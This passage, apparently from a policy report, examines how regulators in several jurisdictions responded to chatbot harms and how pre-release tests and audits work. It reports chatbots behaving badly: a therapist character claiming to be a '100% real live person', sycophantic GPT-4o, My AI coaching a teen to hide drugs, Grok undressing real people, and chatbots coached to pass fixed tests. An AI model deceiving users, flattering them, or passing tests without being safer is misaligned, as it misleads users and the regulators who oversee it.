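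OpenAI had 20 days to report how it had complied. It blocked users in Italy almost immediately and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Garante had not ordered it to take ChatGPT offline, but the company could not practically serve Italians without processing their data.

On April 11 the authority set out its conditions for lifting the order, and it gave OpenAI until April 30 to meet most of them, as Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* explains. OpenAI had to:

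- publish a notice explaining how it used data to train its models;
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to that use;
- let people ask for false information about them to be corrected or deleted;
- base its training on consent or "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that requires weighing the company's purpose against people's rights; and
- ask users in Italy to confirm their age.

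The authority gave OpenAI until September to introduce a stronger system for checking ages. ChatGPT returned on April 28, after OpenAI wrote to the authority describing its changes.

The Garante could check most of these changes by looking at the website. The changes gave people more control over their data, but none required OpenAI to change what ChatGPT told a child. The age check relied on users to tell the truth, so a 12-year-old could get past it by clicking a button. The Garante had warned of a risk from the chatbot's replies, but it let the service resume without evidence that the replies had become safer.

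The investigation continued for another year and a half. In a decision dated November 2, 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for violations that included training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and not notifying it of the March 2023 leak. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. By then OpenAI had operated under the 2023 changes for almost three years. It had made them in four weeks, before any judge examined the case, because it was under threat of losing a national market.

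The Garante could act alone in 2023 because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. OpenAI has since made an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users' data, which puts Ireland's regulator in charge. Other national authorities can now normally take only urgent measures, which last up to three months.

### The fine on Replika's maker

Two months before the ChatGPT order, the Garante had used the same article of the GDPR against Luka, the American company behind Replika. Press reports and tests of the app had shown that it could give children sexually inappropriate replies. Replika asked for a name, email address and gender but did not check ages, even when a user said they were a child. The Garante also worried that an app designed to affect mood could be risky for emotionally fragile adults.

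Luka had 20 days to explain how it would comply. The Garante suspended the restriction in June 2023, subject to conditions. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million, finding that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no age checks when the case began. More than two years after the first order, the Garante still considered the app's age checks deficient.

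Of the Italian and British privacy cases, the Replika case began with the most direct evidence about a chatbot's behavior. But the Garante did not need to show that Replika had made anyone more lonely, distressed or dependent, and the fine is not proof that it did.

### Snap's My AI

Snap launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, for paying Snapchat subscribers on February 27, 2023. Snap had begun considering the idea only in January, and its first risk assessment was dated three days before the launch. It opened the chatbot to all UK users on April 19. In the seven weeks before that, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 35.5% of My AI's average daily UK users.

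The UK version of the GDPR requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it processes data in a way likely to create a high risk to people. The company must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, assess the risks and set out its safeguards. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the company to consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, before the processing starts.

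When the ICO informally asked for the assessment, Snap replied that it was "not minded to share it at this stage". On May 19 the ICO issued a legally binding information notice. Snap handed over one version a week later and three earlier versions with parts redacted, then supplied unredacted copies after the ICO objected. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes these exchanges and the rest of the case.

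In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap. It provisionally found that all four of Snap's assessments were inadequate. In its view, for example, Snap had not properly considered how generative AI changed the data Snap would receive, or the risks of targeting teenagers with advertising. The ICO stressed in *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) that it might still find no violation.

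A final notice would have required Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had written a new assessment and the ICO had confirmed in writing that the assessment complied. If the assessment had been unclear, the chatbot would have stayed offline. Snap submitted a fifth assessment on November 22, while My AI was still available, and defended it at a hearing in December.

The ICO accepted the fifth assessment and closed the case on May 21, 2024. Snap had described the processing in much more detail, examined the risks to teenagers specifically and explained how far each safeguard would reduce them. It had also changed its privacy policy and the notice that new My AI users see. The case is good evidence that a credible threat can improve a company's analysis, but weaker evidence that the chatbot became safer, because the ICO judged the document as of November 2023 and made no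 finding about Snap's wider use of My AI data.

The case over Article 36 ended less convincingly. All four early assessments had recorded a high remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17, but Snap had launched without consulting the ICO. Snap said the rating was a mistake. A senior executive signed a statement that the company had judged the risk to be medium, and that staff had copied the error from one version to the next without noticing it. The ICO remarked on the repetition but accepted the explanation. If it is right, Snap's staff produced four versions without checking the most important conclusion about children.

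None of this showed whether My AI gave teenagers dangerous advice, because a company could describe its data processing perfectly and still release a chatbot that did. In March 2023 a Washington Post columnist had told the chatbot that he was 15, and it had advised him on how to hide the smell of alcohol and cannabis at a party.

### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. That figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which estimated the number of sexualized images of children by extrapolating from a sample. It is not an exact count, and some of the images may not have been illegal.

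X first responded publicly by warning that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. X then limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). That promise depended heavily on local law. In Britain, for example, sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already a crime, but creating one became a crime only on February 6.

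Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia on January 11, and the Philippines followed within days. Malaysia's regulator had already sent two notices to X and Grok's developer, xAI, and complained that the companies' replies relied mainly on users to report harmful images. All three countries had restored access by early February, after the companies promised or introduced safeguards. Indonesia did so conditionally, based on a letter from X describing its measures. The blocks probably added to the pressure on xAI, but so many governments were complaining at once that nobody can isolate the blocks' effect. Reuters reporters who tried Grok in the second half of January still got sexualized images in response to most of their prompts, even after saying that the people shown had not consented.

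Britain and the EU investigated but did not block the service. Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain itself. On January 12, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risk of these images, reduced that risk and removed illegal images quickly. Ofcom called X's announced changes a "welcome development" but kept investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

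Ofcom (2026) said in February that it had sent X binding information requests, and that X could be fined for inaccurate, incomplete or late answers. If Ofcom concludes that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one. Ofcom published another update in October but does not appear to have announced a final decision by early December. In February, the ICO opened a separate investigation into how X and xAI used personal data and whether they had built in adequate safeguards.

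The European Commission opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act on January 26, and it was still undecided on December 3. X had published three annual risk reports by then. Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, its reasoning would also strengthen the argument that OpenAI must assess ordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

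An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which create sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect in the same week. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions will help unless regulators vigorously enforce the existing ones. But the ban lets a regulator act against a tool for what it produces, without first showing that a platform's risk assessment was inadequate.

### The chatbot gap in the UK Online Safety Act

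Ofcom could investigate X but not the creation of illegal images on Grok's separate website and app. The Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023 before companion chatbots became a major political issue, mainly covers three kinds of service:

- services on which users can encounter content from other users, such as X;
- services that search more than one website or database; and
- services that publish pornography, which must check users' ages.

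The Act does not cover a companion app that talks to one person at a time, does not search and cannot produce pornography, even if a child uses it for hours a day. Other chatbots are partly covered, because the Act's duties on illegal content apply to answers for which the chatbot searches the web but generally not to those it composes without searching. The standalone Grok service was subject to the rules on pornography, so Ofcom considered investigating its age checks. Those checks protect children from seeing sexual images, but they do not protect a woman whose photograph an adult user has altered.

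On December 8, 2026, the government opened a consultation on closing this gap. It already had the power to do this under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, so the consultation is mainly about which services to cover and what to require of them. The proposals extend to image, video and audio generators and to tools that act on a user's behalf. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says the consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and that ministers will put regulations before Parliament later in 2027.

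Under the new rules, a chatbot's maker would have to examine how its product might generate illegal content and reduce that risk, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Ofcom could fine a company that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Illegal content includes child sexual abuse material and content that encourages suicide, but not a chatbot's efforts to keep a lonely teenager talking or most replies that feed a delusion. The government also plans to ban sexual conversations between chatbots and minors and to require breaks for users under 18, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026).

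Even the rule on suicide could be difficult to apply to a private chat, because English law, like the American criminal laws the attorneys general cited, criminalizes encouraging suicide only when a person does so intentionally. The regulations would work better if they set out how companies and Ofcom should judge AI-generated text.

Closing the gap would still not give Ofcom the Garante's ability to halt a service within days. Ofcom has to ask a court to block a site or cut off its income, and it generally has to show that the company is still breaking the law. Interim orders are supposed to be quicker, but Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, told a House of Lords committee in a letter, *Online Safety Act*, that in practice they need about as much evidence as full ones. He suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom require a company to take temporary action in urgent cases.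 In January 2026, such a power might have let Ofcom order X to switch off image editing while it investigated. Ofcom has warned that blocking a whole site could seriously affect freedom of expression, so an order limited to one feature would often be better.

### Australia's questions to companion apps

Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices on October 16, 2025, to four companion chatbot providers: Character Technologies, Chai, Chub AI and Glimpse.AI, which makes the app Nomi. The companies had to explain how they had met the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, a set of standards for online services, between July and September 2025. The regulator did not need to suspect a violation to send the notices. eSafety warned that failing to answer could lead to court proceedings and penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

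The notices did not order the companies to change their products, but the companies' answers revealed basic weaknesses. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that none of the four had robust age checks. Neither Nomi, which had seven staff, nor Chub AI had anyone dedicated to safety. Chub AI did not check its models' replies for child sexual abuse material, self-harm or pornography. Instead, it had chosen models it believed were less likely to produce adult content.

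Some of the numbers are easy to misread, because a high count can come from a large service with a working complaints system. Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm in the three months, Chai confirmed 28 and Nomi two. Chub AI had no comparable figure because its terms of service did not mention self-harm, so users had no breaches of that kind to report.

The regulator also asked how often the companies' safety filters made mistakes. Chub AI did not know, and Nomi had not kept its figures. Chai described its error rates only as high, medium or low, while Character.AI said it measured performance in other ways. The answers show which companies had filters, but not how many dangerous messages got through them.

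eSafety did not test any of the claims, and its report contains conflicts that testing could have resolved. It lists Chai among the companies that did not direct users to help after detecting self-harm, but also relays Chai's statement that a special model gave such users "resources and de-escalation". In one place the report says that Nomi had no tools checking replies for self-harm on 17% of its models. In another, it gives the share without tools as 83%. A few test conversations could have shown what Chai and Nomi actually did when a user mentioned suicide.

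All four services changed, but the notices were only part of the reason. eSafety listed Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia as a result of the process, but its detailed report dates the withdrawal to October 1, two weeks before the notices went out. Earlier contact with the regulator may have played a part. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for Australian children in early 2026, after doing so in the United States under pressure from families and regulators there. Chai stopped offering free access on March 8, 2026, the day before binding Australian codes on age-restricted material took effect. A company that breaks those codes and then ignores a direction to comply can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, which was probably a stronger reason to act than the notices. Nomi promised better age checks.

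Under the codes, the regulator can order a company to fix a specific failure. eSafety (2026) announced that it gave a "nudify" service such an order in May 2026. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* names none of the four companion providers in entries up to November, but the regulator withheld several companies' names. On November 25, Australia's Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care, which makes technology companies responsible for preventing online harm, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026).

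### Compliance and harm

In the privacy cases, regulators tested whether companies complied with privacy law. Italy's authority could restrict ChatGPT within days because it did not have to show that the chatbot had injured anyone. A regulator that waited for such proof might act years too late. The drawback was that OpenAI and Snap could satisfy regulators by fixing notices, legal grounds and documents. Replika is a partial exception because tests of its replies helped prompt the order, but the fine was still for privacy violations.

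Grok's case is different because the harm is largely in the image. A sexual image made from a real child's photograph violates that child whether or not anyone can measure later distress. Regulators could see many of the images on X, so they did not need a clinical study to know something had gone badly wrong. But British and European regulators are investigating whether X assessed and managed the risk properly, which takes much longer to establish than the existence of the images.

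In Australia, the evidence closest to actual harm came from a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 about AI assistants and companions, which eSafety ran separately from the notices. Of those who had used one, 3% said it had suggested that it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. These are children's recollections, and most of those children had used general assistants, so the figure cannot be attributed to the four companies. It does show that the problem extends beyond companion apps.

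Before allowing a product to return, a regulator could require the company to pass specified tests, such as long conversations with accounts posing as distressed teenagers, and then repeat some of the tests itself. The results would not prove what happens to real users, but they would reveal more about the product's safety than a letter describing new safeguards. In November 2026, Julie Inman Grant, who heads eSafety, similarly called for regulators to have the technical skills and powers to examine AI systems independently, because company policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

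## Tests and risk assessments required before release

Most companies in China must test a chatbot and file the results with the government before the public can use it. From July 2027, California will require a written risk assessment before a company releases a companion chatbot to users under 18. The Chinese test has numerical pass marks, whereas California will let companies choose their own tests and decide what result is good enough.

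### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment and a government filing for generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, a category broad enough to cover most general chatbots. Companies file through their local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. An app built on an already filed model needs only a simpler local registration. By February 28, 2026, 796 services had completed the filing and 481 apps or features had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

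The company tests its own model first, usually by following a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The standard took effect on November 1, 2025, and followed a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but its drafters designed it to support the filing process, so companies have good reason to follow it. The drafters included Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, whose own models have to pass the tests.

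A company must assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and update them at least once a month. It also needs two smaller sets, one of questions the chatbot should refuse and one of questions it should answer. Testers then draw random samples from all three.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
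| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

In the first test, people check one sample of answers and software checks another, and each sample must reach 90%. The third test prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every question.

Chinese officials also run their own tests. In 2024 they questioned models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba and examined their training data and safety procedures, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. Regulators have sometimes demanded far more questions than the current minimum. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000. In February 2026,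 Beijing officials said the average filing there now took two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

### A chatbot that passes with unsafe answers

Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions and 930 of the answers (93%) are acceptable. In two other tests, the chatbot refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96.7%) and 9 of the 300 it should answer (3%). It passes all three tests, even though it gave 70 unacceptable answers in the first.

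Those 70 could include every answer about self-harm. Danger to a person's physical or mental health is one of the 31 risks, but only 20 questions in the bank have to cover it. If the bank has 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 10 of those 20. A chatbot that answered all 10 dangerously and everything else perfectly would score 99%.

The questions concentrate on risky subjects, so the 70 failures do not mean that 7% of ordinary conversations would go wrong. Testers also score replies to individual questions, so a pass is weak evidence about long conversations. The Raine lawyers read OpenAI's results as showing that GPT-4o did much worse on self-harm over several turns than on single prompts.

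The standard gives more weight to politics than to health. Its first group of risks, which it classes as violations of "socialist core values", includes subversion of the state and harm to the national image alongside terrorism, violence and pornography. Each risk in that group needs at least 50 questions, so subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism together need at least 150, compared with 20 for physical and mental health.

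The refusal test further favors political risks over health. Its question bank must include at least 20 questions on each of those three political risks, 60 in all, but need not include any on health. A sample of 300 from a bank of 500 would contain about 36 of the 60. A chatbot that answered all 36 could refuse at most 264 questions, or 88%, and would fail. One that answered only the questions on separatism, about 12 of the 300, could still refuse 96% and pass. A company that used the minimum numbers could therefore release a chatbot that failed every question on self-harm, but not one that answered every question on all three political risks.

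In China, the test questions that a chatbot should answer must cover the country's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Companies therefore cannot have the chatbot refuse all political questions, and must train it to give acceptable answers. A foreign regulator should not treat a Chinese filing as evidence that a chatbot is safe for a distressed teenager.

### China's rules for companion services

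On July 15, 2026, China introduced additional rules, which deal much more directly with dependence and self-harm, for services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. Companies also may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, the company must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

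A company must assess a companion service and report to the provincial cyberspace office:

- before launching the service or adding companion features to an existing one;
- when new technology significantly changes the service;
- when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users; and
- when a risk may affect national security or the public interest.

The user threshold is low enough to cover fairly small apps, unlike the European Union's threshold of 45 million. The company must describe how it identifies users in extreme distress, how it handles complaints, how long people use the service and how old they are. The FTC demanded similar information from American companies in 2025, but only once, and years after some of the products had come out.

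The companion rules do not set a pass mark. Provincial officials review the reports in writing once a year. They share the information with other government departments, according to a Japanese translation of the rules by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). Officials can inspect a company that has failed to do an assessment, but a company that submits a plausible report may never face an independent test of its chatbot.

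Fines are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Companies probably have a stronger reason to comply because app stores must check a companion app's assessment and filing before listing it.

The rules exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions. They could cover or exclude a general chatbot that people also confide in, and ChatGPT's status under the EU's Digital Services Act is similarly unclear. If regulators classify such a chatbot by its advertised purpose, they may overlook the users who have become attached to it.

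### Adam's Law in California

California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026, after the State Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 64 to 4. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available in the state, with exceptions for some university and workplace tools. The definition of a companion chatbot comes from an earlier law, SB 243, and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT probably qualifies, because the definition covers any chatbot with these capabilities, however its maker advertises it.

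Most of the duties apply only to companies that allow users under 18. A company that excludes minors must still check ages and publish a general description of how it does so, but it does not have to write a risk assessment or pay for an audit. This gives companies a reason to exclude minors, as Character Technologies did when it barred them from open-ended chats in 2025. No company has to assess the risks to adults, such as the delusions at issue in the suit over Suzanne Adams's death.

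From July 1, 2027, a company that accepts minors must assess a companion chatbot before releasing it or substantially modifying it. The assessment must address four kinds of harm to children:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child";
- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy; and
- unlawful discrimination.

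For each one, the company must summarize the results of "any evaluation" it has done, describe its methods, cite the public tests and research it used, and name any outside experts it consulted. If it relied only on public tests, it must justify that choice. The word "any" is a weak point, because a company might argue that it can report having done no evaluation of a particular harm. The state could reply that such an assessment would not be "comprehensive", as the law requires.

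The company must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it has found. It does not need a minimum score or the state's permission to release the chatbot. But the law sets fixed limits for minors, including default caps of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change.

Outside auditors will check compliance. A chatbot already on the market must have its first audit by January 1, 2029, and one released after that date must be audited before launch. Audits then repeat every two years, and a company also needs one before any substantial modification that its own assessment shows will increase the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The rules on auditors' independence depend partly on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027.

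The public will see little of this evidence. The company does not have to publish its risk assessment or send it to the state, but auditors can read it. After an audit, the company has 30 business days to send the attorney general a summary and 90 days to post a more general summary on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause", with reasonable redactions, and must keep it confidential except when using it for enforcement.

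Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. Families can sue over some violations that harm a child, such as a missing crisis protocol, but not over a missing risk assessment.

### Reports under SB 243 and bans in New York

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 243 has required companies to have a protocol for keeping companion chatbots from producing suicidal content and for referring users in crisis to help. From July 1, 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

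The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in crisis, because the software detects distress better, or because more people use the chatbot. Regulators would also need the number of users and an estimate of how many crises the software missed, but the law does not require companies to report either.

SB 1119 repeals SB 243's separate duties toward users a company knows are minors, such as reminding them at least every three hours to take a break. The repeal has no start date, so under California's usual rule it should take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacement duties begin. Unless lawmakers correct this, children will have less protection under these two laws in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026.

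On October 28, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18, starting January 1, 2027, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. An earlier state law, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to detect signs of self-harm, refer users to crisis services and remind them every three hours that they are not talking to a human, according to the public radio station WSHU (2025).

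The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers almost any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, with exceptions for limited tools such as customer service bots. A chatbot may not flatter the user, express personal opinions, suggest that it is human or encourage secrecy unless the company has determined that the user is an adult. The company cannot rely on the user's word alone. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

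| Law | Duty on the company | Fixed standard for the product | Who receives the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's general rules | Test the model and file before launch | Numerical pass marks | Regulators |
| China's companion rules | Assess the service before launch and at set points | Bans on certain conduct, with no score | Provincial regulators |
| SB 1119 | Assess before release from July 2027; audit from 2029 | Limits for minors, with no score | Auditors; the attorney general and public get summaries |
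| SB 243 | Keep a crisis protocol and report yearly from July 2027 | No suicidal content without a protocol against it | Office of Suicide Prevention and the public |
| New York's 2026 law | Check ages and remove banned features | Twelve prohibited features for minors | Nobody automatically |

New York's 2026 law does not require an assessment, an audit or a report. An investigator with a test account could still find a violation in a single reply, without proving that anyone was hurt. But some of the bans would be hard to apply. For example, telling a student that an essay is good could be flattery or accurate feedback. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined and that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

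### The case for assessment before release

The main argument for requiring assessments before release is timing. OpenAI built its tests for mental health and emotional reliance only after releasing GPT-5. SB 1119 would require a company in that position to consider severe psychological harm to children before launch. If the company had no results to report, its auditor could see that it hadn't checked for this harm.

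An assessment also creates a record of what the company knew. A written assessment before GPT-4o's release would have shown whether OpenAI had considered that its safeguards might weaken in long conversations. But a company's lawyers will realize this too, and may encourage staff to describe serious risks vaguely.

The state could also act against a company whose assessment was missing or careless, without having to show that its chatbot caused a death.

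### Costs and small companies

Industry groups opposed earlier drafts of SB 1119. American Innovators Network argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A coalition led by CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, argued in *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) that there were too few capable AI auditors, that audits generally do not improve safety and that they could expose trade secrets. The coalition also called "severe" emotional harm highly subjective.

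Lawmakers answered several of these complaints. Small companies don't need audits until 2032, and companies can assess similar chatbots together or reuse an assessment done for another law if its scope and effect are substantially similar. Companies can also restrict what auditors copy or take away. The "reasonable child" standard makes judging emotional harm somewhat less subjective, but it could lead companies to overlook children who are unusually vulnerable to dependence on a chatbot. Suicide should be covered regardless of that standard, as foreseeable physical harm.

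These changes reduced the evidence the law will produce. An April 2026 version required annual audits and reporting by the attorney general, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. CalChamber's letter shows that an earlier draft would also have let the attorney general share audits with qualified researchers. The final law includes neither the annual audits nor researcher access to audits.

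Exempting small companies is the most questionable concession, because a small company can make a dangerous product. A company like Nomi's maker, with seven staff and nobody dedicated to safety, would still have to write a risk assessment in California if it accepted minors, but for several years no auditor would have to read it. Lawmakers could have based the threshold on how many children use a chatbot, much as China bases its own on total users, or helped small companies pay for audits.

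### Tests written to be passed

A fixed test encourages companies to train for it. In China, specialized agencies now coach companies through the government's test, according to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A chatbot can learn to handle familiar questions without becoming safer when users reword them.

Companies may also behave differently once the test is over. In 2024, a developer at a Shanghai internet company said that once models go live, "no one pays attention anymore", according to Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*. Some companies reportedly blocked almost all questions about President Xi Jinping after launch to avoid trouble, although the official test limits refusals. This is one developer's account, relayed secondhand, but it gives regulators good reason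 to test the live product as well as the version a company submits.

Updating the questions monthly makes coaching harder, and officials can keep their own questions secret. California avoids the problem of a known exam but lets a company choose tests it expects to do well on. Requiring companies to explain their reliance on public tests is a modest check. A stronger one would be a separate minimum score for each serious harm, using secret questions and long conversations, so that good answers on copyright could not offset dangerous answers on self-harm.

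### Different rules in different states

A company that operates nationally may have to build several versions of the same chatbot. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, TechNet, an industry group, complained that SB 1119 overlapped with SB 243. California's and New York's rules conflict more sharply. California requires a chatbot's long-term memory to be off by default for minors, but parents can turn it on. New York prohibits a chatbot from using a minor's health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before, even with parental consent.

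California's definition of long-term memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe. New York's ban has no such exception, so a company might decide that its chatbot is not allowed to use what a teenager said about suicide yesterday to interpret an ambiguous message today. A court might read the ban more narrowly, but the attorney general could settle the question sooner with a rule.

The usual answer to differing state rules is for companies to follow the strictest one everywhere, which works for time limits but less well when one state prohibits information that another treats as a safeguard. The Business Council of New York State argued that the New York bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Companies may also challenge compulsory assessments in court as a violation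 of free speech. A single federal standard would reduce the cost of compliance, but it would prevent regulators from comparing the results of different approaches while nobody knows which one works best.

### Models that change after release

An assessment describes one version of a chatbot, and companies update their chatbots often. China's standard requires a new in-house assessment after an "important" update. SB 1119 requires one before any update that "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. In both cases, the company is the first to judge whether an update qualifies.

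The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how difficult it can be to judge whether an update needs a risk assessment. A company that expected such an update to make its chatbot slightly friendlier might decide not to assess it. An assessment would have found the problem only if it had included a test for sycophancy.

Requiring a full assessment for every update could delay urgent repairs. A company that discovers its chatbot is giving dangerous advice should fix it the same day. SB 1119 requires the extra audit only for changes that increase the risk to children, but its assessment requirement has no emergency exception. Regulators could let a company release an urgent safety fix immediately and assess it within a few days.

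Ten updates in a row could each be too minor to require an assessment, even if together they turned a homework helper into something closer to a confidant. To catch this, a company should compare each new version with the last one it assessed, as well as with the version it is replacing, and run the same short set of safety tests each time.

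## How harm from chatbots is measured

A regulator needs a measure of harm to compare two versions of a chatbot or decide whether a safeguard works. Researchers can question the chatbot and grade its replies, look for warning signs in real users' conversations, or follow users over time. Grading replies is cheap, so many published figures come from it. Studies that follow users can show whether a chatbot leaves them worse off, but most have been short and far too small to detect deaths.

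On November 20, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, published a short *Science & Tech Spotlight* paper on chatbots and mental health. The paper lists potential harm and unproven effectiveness among the main problems, and reports experts' warnings that the field needs more high-quality studies. The Food and Drug Administration had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, wrote that much of what is known comes from short-term studies or company disclosures.

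*The Unproven Cure*, a 2026 post on the blog SmarterArticles, summarizes an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine*. The reviewers screened 3,137 papers, kept 119 and catalogued 22 types of mental health harm. For hallucination, bias and sycophancy, they could not establish how often each occurs or how it affects users.

### Tests of companion apps and crisis replies

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested nine companion and therapy apps and published the results in February 2025. The summary of its *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico’s Nederland* (2025) describes tests of whether the apps were open and consistent about being AI, how they responded to mental health problems, and what they did in a crisis. In the crisis tests, the testers hinted at danger through words or an action, or stated it openly. They recorded whether the app referred the user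 to help, which the apps hardly ever did. When asked whether it was a person, one therapist character answered "100% real live person". Dutch News' *Companion, therapy chatbots can be “addictive and damaging”* (2025) reports that the regulator also found the apps worked less well in Dutch than in English.

A yes-or-no result for each of nine apps shows that the weakness was widespread, but it does not give a failure rate for any one app. A referral is also only a proxy for safety. A chatbot could give a crisis line's number and then continue discussing methods, or it could keep someone safe for an hour without mentioning a number.

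Later tests have found similar problems. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. The Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* describes a test of five therapist characters on Character.AI, several of which encouraged negative attitudes toward medical professionals. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a page by the maker of a competing app, collects other published tests. In one, a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts (29%). With so few scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. The test shows that the banner was unreliable, but it is too small for a later score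 of 6 out of 14 to count as an improvement.

Medical advice is easier to grade, because doctors can compare an answer with accepted practice. SmarterArticles also describes a study from February 2026 in which 16 physicians rated four chatbots' answers to the same 222 patient questions, 888 answers in all. They judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13.5% of GPT-4o's. The samples are large enough to support that difference, though nobody knows how many patients would have acted on the unsafe answers.

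### Accounts that pose as children

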